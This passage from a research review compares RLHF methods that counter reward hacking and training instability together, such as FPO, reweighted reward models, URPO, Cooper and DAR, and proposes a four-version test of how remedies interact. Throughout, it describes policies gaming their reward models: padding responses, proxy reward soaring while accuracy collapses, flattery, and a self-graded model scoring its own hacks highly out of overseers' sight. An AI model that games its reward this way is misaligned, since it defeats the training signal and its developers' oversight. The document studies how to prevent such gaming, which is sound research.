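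In the main toy experiment, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward is a narrow peak of height 10. The reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units and trains on the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true reward settled close to the peak. Without FPO, either widening the reward model's layers to 256 units or keeping every past sample also largely prevented the drift. Keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably prevent it. The result from keeping every sample agrees with the benefit Wolf and colleagues found from pooling comparisons.

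For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. The policy generated eight responses, and the program selected one for it to imitate, using scores with or without the correction. The reward model then trained on a comparison between the selected response and one from a frozen copy of the initial model. A larger language model judged the finished policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

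| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true reward, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true reward, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is not a fair measure of foresight because that version used the true reward for all eight candidates, while standard training selected by the reward model alone. A developer with access to the true reward of every candidate could pick the one with the highest.

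The "true reward" in this experiment measured how probable a response was under the frozen Llama model, which was also the policy's starting point. The correction therefore favoured responses typical of the initial model, much as a KL penalty would. The standard runs had no explicit KL penalty, and adding one would show how much of the gain comes from foresight.

Lookahead is the fairer test because it selects candidates without using the true reward. In 93% of cases, it correctly identified whether the reward model was overrating a candidate. But its lead over standard training is small and comes from a single training run. The one-sided p-value was 0.029, or about 0.06 two-sided.

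Only the reward model's last layer was trainable. This makes its loss convex, so the theory fits better than in the toy experiment, but it also prevents the reward model from learning new features. The toy results suggest that such a limited reward model is especially prone to collapse, so the benefit may be smaller with a fully trainable one.

### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons instead, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. The weight of a comparison between y_w and y_l is

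w = [πₜ(y_w|x) · πₜ(y_l|x)] / [π₀(y_w|x) · π₀(y_l|x)]

When the toy policy pads 54% of the time, a comparison between a padded and a good response gets a weight of about 53, and one between a plain and a good response gets 0.13. With unlimited data, training with these weights produces the reward model that best fits the current policy's responses. The weights matter only if the reward model is too simple to be accurate on every response, since otherwise more data would correct its errors without weighting.

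With limited data, a few comparisons can dominate training. Of 1,000 comparisons in the toy example, only about eight would involve a padded and a good response, and a few labelling mistakes among them could distort the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 53 into 1.004 and 0.13 into 0.998. Long responses have more extreme probability ratios, but the weights are still much closer to equal than they should be in theory.

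The method also resets the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy whenever the reward model changes. In a summarisation experiment with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate, averaged over three seeds, was 73.6% with this method and 62.9% with PPO. An ablation with one seed examines the effects of the method's parts separately.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
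| PPO with a reset value model | 60.0% |
| PPO with a reset reference model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Resetting the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, without any change to the reward model. Retraining adds the other 4.2, but some of that could come from training a new reward model rather than from the weights. A run with equal weights would separate the two effects.

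### One model as policy and judge

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate reward model. A single language model generates eight responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains on those scores with GRPO. The same training run includes mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and existing preference data on which the model practises judging. Its reward for judging is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it gets wrong. A judge that ranked the toy responses in the order padded, good, plain would get one pair right and two wrong, for a reward of −1/3.

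For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on checkable problems and on judging, so that it judges reasonably well before it grades itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, this approach scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for GRPO with a separately trained judge, and raised the average mathematics score from 32.7 to 35.7.

Without the preference data, training raised the model's RewardBench score only from 57.2 to 62.4. With preference data and checkable problems, the model scored 85.2, above the separate judge's 83.6. But that run included no self-graded prompts, so it doesn't show that a model's judgement improves while it grades itself.

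Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model also removes a safeguard, because every update to the policy changes how responses are scored. If the model starts to favour padding, it can both write more of it and score it more highly. The preference data limits this only for the kinds of response it contains. Lu and colleagues report no gold reward during training, so such hacking could go unnoticed.

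### The loop becomes steadier, but the policy updates may not

Retraining the reward model can make policy updates less stable. PPO's value model is trained to predict the old reward model's scores, so its predictions become wrong when the reward model changes. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value model at each switch and found that rounds of 100,000 samples worked better than shorter ones. They suggest this is because the new value model is inaccurate early in each round. Lu and colleagues used no value model, but they also removed the KL penalty, and their training collapsed on the standard Llama-3.1-8B. It worked only after they switched to a version with extra training in reasoning.

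*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training can stay stable when the reward model is updated alongside the policy. It updates the reward model at every GRPO step on mathematics problems. A checking program picks one of the policy's correct solutions, a language model alters it to make it wrong, and the reward model trains on the pair. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

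| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's proxy reward jumped to nearly its maximum around step 120 while the policy's accuracy collapsed. GRPO was stable with the checking program's reward, so the cause was reward hacking rather than faulty policy updates. The updated reward model's accuracy on a benchmark stayed within about half a point of 89.7%, close to the fixed model's 89.4%, so updating probably protected the policy by making the reward model more accurate on the policy's current responses. Updating the reward model gained only half a point over using the checking program directly, and that program is unavailable for most RLHF tasks.

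### What fresh human labels would add

Reweighting and foresight make better use of existing judgements, but neither can show whether a new kind of response is good. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested whether a developer could correct a reward model without collecting more human judgements. They first trained a policy for clinical counselling. During training, a language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as starting replies with "Okay", and wrote a penalty for each. They then built about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred response triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000.

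A policy trained against the new reward model still hacked it, mostly in different ways. The preferred responses in the new data were all chosen from the top quarter of the original reward model's scores, so that model's other errors probably passed into the new data. People judging the same pairs could have objected to faults not on the list.

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests that fresh labels help even when their number doesn't increase. A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons was much harder to hack than the first round's model, which was trained on the same number of comparisons. Their gold model was perfectly consistent, but human labellers often disagree, so human labels would probably bring smaller gains per comparison.

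Fresh labels also can't correct a bias that the labellers share. For example, more thumbs-up ratings from users would probably not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery.

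## Whether joint methods beat well-tuned separate remedies

The studies described so far don't show that a joint method beats separate remedies tuned with the same care. Most of them compare a new method with a few standard algorithms, and none tests a remedy for reward hacking and a remedy for instability separately and in combination. The closest test combined two remedies for reward hacking, and their benefits overlapped.

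### A test with four versions of the same run

A joint method might produce a better final model, bring a larger gain than the sum of the gains from two separate remedies, or reach the same result with less tuning. The sum of the gains matters for the argument by He and colleagues that the KL penalty and clipping conflict. If the two conflict, using both should bring less than the sum of their separate gains, and a joint objective should recover some of the shortfall.

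Testing this takes four versions of the same training run: one with neither remedy, two with one remedy each, and one with both. The table gives invented win rates for three possible outcomes.

| Version (invented numbers) | Gains add up | Remedies conflict | Remedies reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Remedy for reward hacking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Remedy for instability | 46% | 46% | 46% |
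| Both | 56% | 52% | 61% |
| Interaction, in points | 0 | −4 | +5 |

The interaction is the score with both remedies, minus the score with each remedy alone, plus the score with neither. In the case where the remedies conflict, using both still gives the highest score of the four versions. A study that compared only the version with both remedies and the version with neither would report a gain of 12 points and miss the conflict.

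Testing a joint method requires a fifth run, to compare with the run that uses both remedies separately. In the case where the separate remedies conflict, a score of 56% would mean the joint method had removed the conflict, while 52% would mean that merging the remedies had gained nothing except perhaps simpler code.

Percentages can mislead near the top of the scale. Suppose a model scores 80% with neither remedy, 90% with one, 88% with the other and 95% with both. Adding the separate gains in percentage points gives an expected score of 98%, so the remedies seem to conflict. Adding them in log odds gives 94%, so they seem to reinforce each other slightly. DAR's 98% win rate on summaries is high enough for this to matter.

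### Making the comparison fair

Every version needs the same number of tuning runs. If all settings were equally good and each measurement had a random error of one point, the best of 20 settings would look 0.7 points better on average than the best of five. DAR's search was larger than its competitors' by roughly this 20-to-five margin. Luck of this kind can't explain DAR's seven-point lead over GRPO, but a wider search can also find settings that really are better. Rerunning the winning settings with fresh seeds would remove the effect of luck but not the advantage of a wider search.

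Researchers could measure tuning effort directly by reporting the score of every setting they tried. Suppose 8 of 20 settings work well for a joint method, but only 2 of 20 for the separate remedies. A developer who tried three settings at random would find a good one 81% of the time with the joint method and 28% of the time with the separate remedies, even if the best models from the two approaches were equally good.

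Comparisons should report the gold or human score alongside the divergence from the initial model, measured the same way for every version. Otherwise, a version that only learns more slowly can look more resistant to hacking. They should also report final scores, because some policies remain good even far from the initial model, as PET's did. The KL divergence between successive policies would show whether a remedy had made the updates steadier.

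An interaction combines four noisy averages, so its standard error is twice that of a single average. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, three seeds per version give the interaction a standard error of 2.3 points. Even the invented interaction of +5 would then be hard to tell from chance. Five seeds would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points and make the interaction fairly clear. A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. In He and colleagues' second set-up, the spread across three seeds ranged from 0.4 to 5.8 points, depending on the method and task.

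The test set must also be large enough. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 examples to 500. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500.

### Two remedies with overlapping benefits

Miao and colleagues come closest to the four-version design. They trained policies with a standard reward model and with InfoRM, each with and without a KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to compare each of these four policies with a fifth, trained with InfoRM and the IBL penalty. The table shows how often each of the four beat the fifth on harmless prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The last column gives the score that both remedies together would reach if their separate gains were simply added.

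| Model | Neither | KL penalty | InfoRM | Both | Both, if gains added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 20.3% | 36.7% | 38.6% | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 16.4% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.6% | 37.5% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 48.0% | 75.4% |

Using both remedies gave the best result for every model, but the combined gain was 8 to 27 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The shortfall remains when the gains are measured in log odds. Two remedies for the same fault should behave like this, because the second has less left to correct.

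On helpful prompts, where InfoRM alone showed little hacking, adding the KL penalty lowered all four models' scores by 11 to 20 points.

These results don't show how a remedy for hacking interacts with one for instability, because InfoRM and the KL penalty both mainly target hacking. The main tables also don't report the spread between seeds, so the exact size of each shortfall is uncertain.

### What each study compared

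The table covers the main joint methods and the methods whose developers expected them to help with both problems.

| Method | Versions compared | Was the evaluator separate from the training signal? | Could a different KL strength explain the gain? | Models and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAR, He and colleagues | Standard algorithms; DAR; DAR without the pull to the initial model | Yes in the main tables, no in the PPO test | Unlikely against RLOO and GRPO | 7B, three seeds |
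| Resets, Ackermann and colleagues | KL penalty with and without resets | Partly: the gold model also labelled the training comparisons | Unlikely: they tested weaker and falling penalties | 0.5B to 2.8B, one result per model |
| Resets, Huang and colleagues | Fixed reference; resets | No: the true reward served for both | No: the targets were nearly the same | Simulated task, exact gradients |
| Gradient penalty, Ackermann and colleagues | No penalty; KL penalty; resets; gradient penalty | Partly: the judge of instructions also labelled the comparisons | Unlikely on instructions, possible in mathematics | 0.5B to 3B, some runs repeated three times |
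| PAR, Fu and colleagues | Unchanged and shaped rewards, with and without a value model | Yes | Partly | 2B to 9B |
| SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues | GRPO with and without the correction; other remedies | Partly: the gold model also guided tuning | Unlikely: they tuned every method | 1B to 3B, several seeds |
| InfoRM and IBL, Miao and colleagues | Two reward models with and without KL; InfoRM with IBL | Yes | Possibly on helpful prompts | 7B to 8B, four models |
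| UARM, Pan and colleagues | Reward predictions only | No policy to evaluate | Not tested | One reward model |
| FPO, Gauthier and colleagues | Standard training; two forms of FPO | Yes | Yes: no run had an explicit KL penalty | 1B, one run |

Several of the missing versions would be easy to add. For example, He et al. searched values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so they never ran DAR with only the penalty on distance from the initial model (α = 1). Running that version with αβ unchanged would show what the second penalty adds.

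In their main comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues tested the gradient penalty only as a replacement for the KL penalty. A run with both could show whether the two penalties prevent different failures. In the earlier study of off-policy reward correction, every run that retrained the reward model also reset the reference, so it can't show whether either step makes the other more effective.

The evaluators marked "partly" can't detect mistakes in the labels, because the same model supplied both the labels and the final judgement. To detect them, a study would need human raters or a judge that had no part in training.

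### Tests by other groups

Researchers have rarely tested these methods against one another. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a KL penalty, and He and colleagues compared DAR with standard algorithms, but neither group compared resets with DAR. Ackermann and colleagues also tested resets for DPO, the clearest case of one group testing another's idea, and did not find the large gain that Gorbatovski and colleagues had reported for one model. The models and tasks differed, so the later result does not contradict the earlier one, but it limits how far the earlier one generalises.

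Miao and colleagues also compared separate remedies. They tested a standard reward model with a KL penalty, ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models into one. Neither the ensembles nor WARM used a KL penalty. On harmless prompts, the standard model with the KL penalty did better against the common opponent than WARM or any of the ensembles. On helpful prompts, it did worse than all of them. Both patterns held for all four models.

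The benchmark did not include an ensemble combined with a KL penalty. Coste and colleagues had found that an ensemble needed only a very small penalty to eliminate overoptimisation. A joint method should have to beat that combination before anyone calls it better than separate remedies.

### What developers do

Developers disagree about whether to use the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open-weight models, dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the policy could move further from the initial model. The developers of Kimi, another open-weight family, kept it to keep training stable. A paper by He and colleagues notes that DAPO, an open system for reinforcement learning on checkable problems, also omits the penalty. ProRL and DeepSeekMath kept the penalty but changed its reference model during training.

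Kimi's reason for the KL penalty differs from the usual one, which is to prevent reward hacking. If the penalty also stabilises training, ordinary RLHF already includes something close to a joint remedy, and a comparison whose baseline omits the penalty will overstate the benefit of any new method.

These recipes are weak evidence about RLHF with a learned reward model, because a program that checks answers leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language-model judge gives the scores. A recipe's success also doesn't show that each part was necessary. The recipes all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may use different ones.

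### Failures met in practice

Verma lists 17 failures from training runs on one or a few GPUs, where a program computed the rewards, and gives the signs, causes and first fixes for each. Five are forms of unstable optimisation, and in three others the reward or the response length rises but the answers don't improve. The table shows these eight. The other nine concern wrong tokens or prompts, learning from a second model, or infrastructure, such as a disk that fills up with checkpoints.

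| Failure | Sign | First fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 | Raise the upper clipping limit to 1.28; lower the learning rate |
| Advantage collapse | All responses in a group get the same score | Choose different prompts; use larger groups |
| Late collapse | Training is stable for about 80 steps, then fails suddenly | Reduce the learning rate over time |
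| Exploding ratios | Probability ratios and gradients spike | Use one ratio per response; lower the learning rate |
| Wrong clipping limit | Training fails at the first step | Use the limit designed for the algorithm |
| Length bias | Responses lengthen while accuracy levels off | Average the loss within each response first |
| Repetition | Responses turn into nonsense while the reward holds or rises | Set the KL coefficient to at least 0.005; penalise repetition |
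| Reference drift | Reward rises, held-out scores fall, and divergence keeps growing | Set the KL coefficient to at least 0.001 |

These fixes each address a different fault. The closest to a joint remedy is counting the KL penalty as part of the reward, which ordinary RLHF already does. Length bias resembles reward hacking, but Verma traces it to how the program averages the loss over tokens, so a better reward model wouldn't fix it.

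Developers need to loosen clipping to counter entropy collapse and strengthen the KL penalty to counter repetition and drift, so they must be able to adjust the two controls independently. DAR allows this because α and β together can produce any pair of penalty strengths, but a joint method with a single coefficient would not.

Verma also advises keeping the reference model fixed unless the algorithm is designed for a moving one, because updating it weakens the pull towards the initial model. This agrees with the algebra of exact resets, but resets did improve results on summaries. The catalogue lists the faults one practitioner met with checkable rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how common each fault is when the reward comes from people's preferences.

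### From small models to large ones

Nearly all the evidence on joint methods comes from models with about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but some of it applies at any size. The proof that exact resets are equivalent to a weaker KL penalty doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and neither does the limit that DAR approaches with exact steps. Small experiments can also show that a failure is possible and identify its cause.

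On everyday instructions, the gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, while resets went from slightly ahead of the KL penalty to behind it. These trends are a poor guide to which method would work best on a model a hundred times larger, especially since most of the results come from single runs.

Large models can also fail in ways small ones don't. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Verma reports that about 10% of the chosen subnetworks can change in a single policy update. A token's probability can then jump even after a small change to the weights, which makes its probability ratio unreliable. This fault wouldn't occur in an experiment on a small model that isn't a mixture of experts, so the resulting ranking of remedies for instability could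 be wrong for large ones.

Evaluation also gets harder as models get larger. A judge such as GPT-4 is much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter policy and can detect many of its faults. For the strongest models, no stronger judge exists, and people may miss subtle errors in the responses.

The full test also requires 60 runs, since each of the four versions needs ten tuning runs and five final runs. This is practical for a model with 1 billion parameters but not for the largest models. Researchers could instead run the full test at several small sizes and check whether the interaction keeps the same sign. They would then need only two versions at large scale, the joint method and the best combination of separate remedies.
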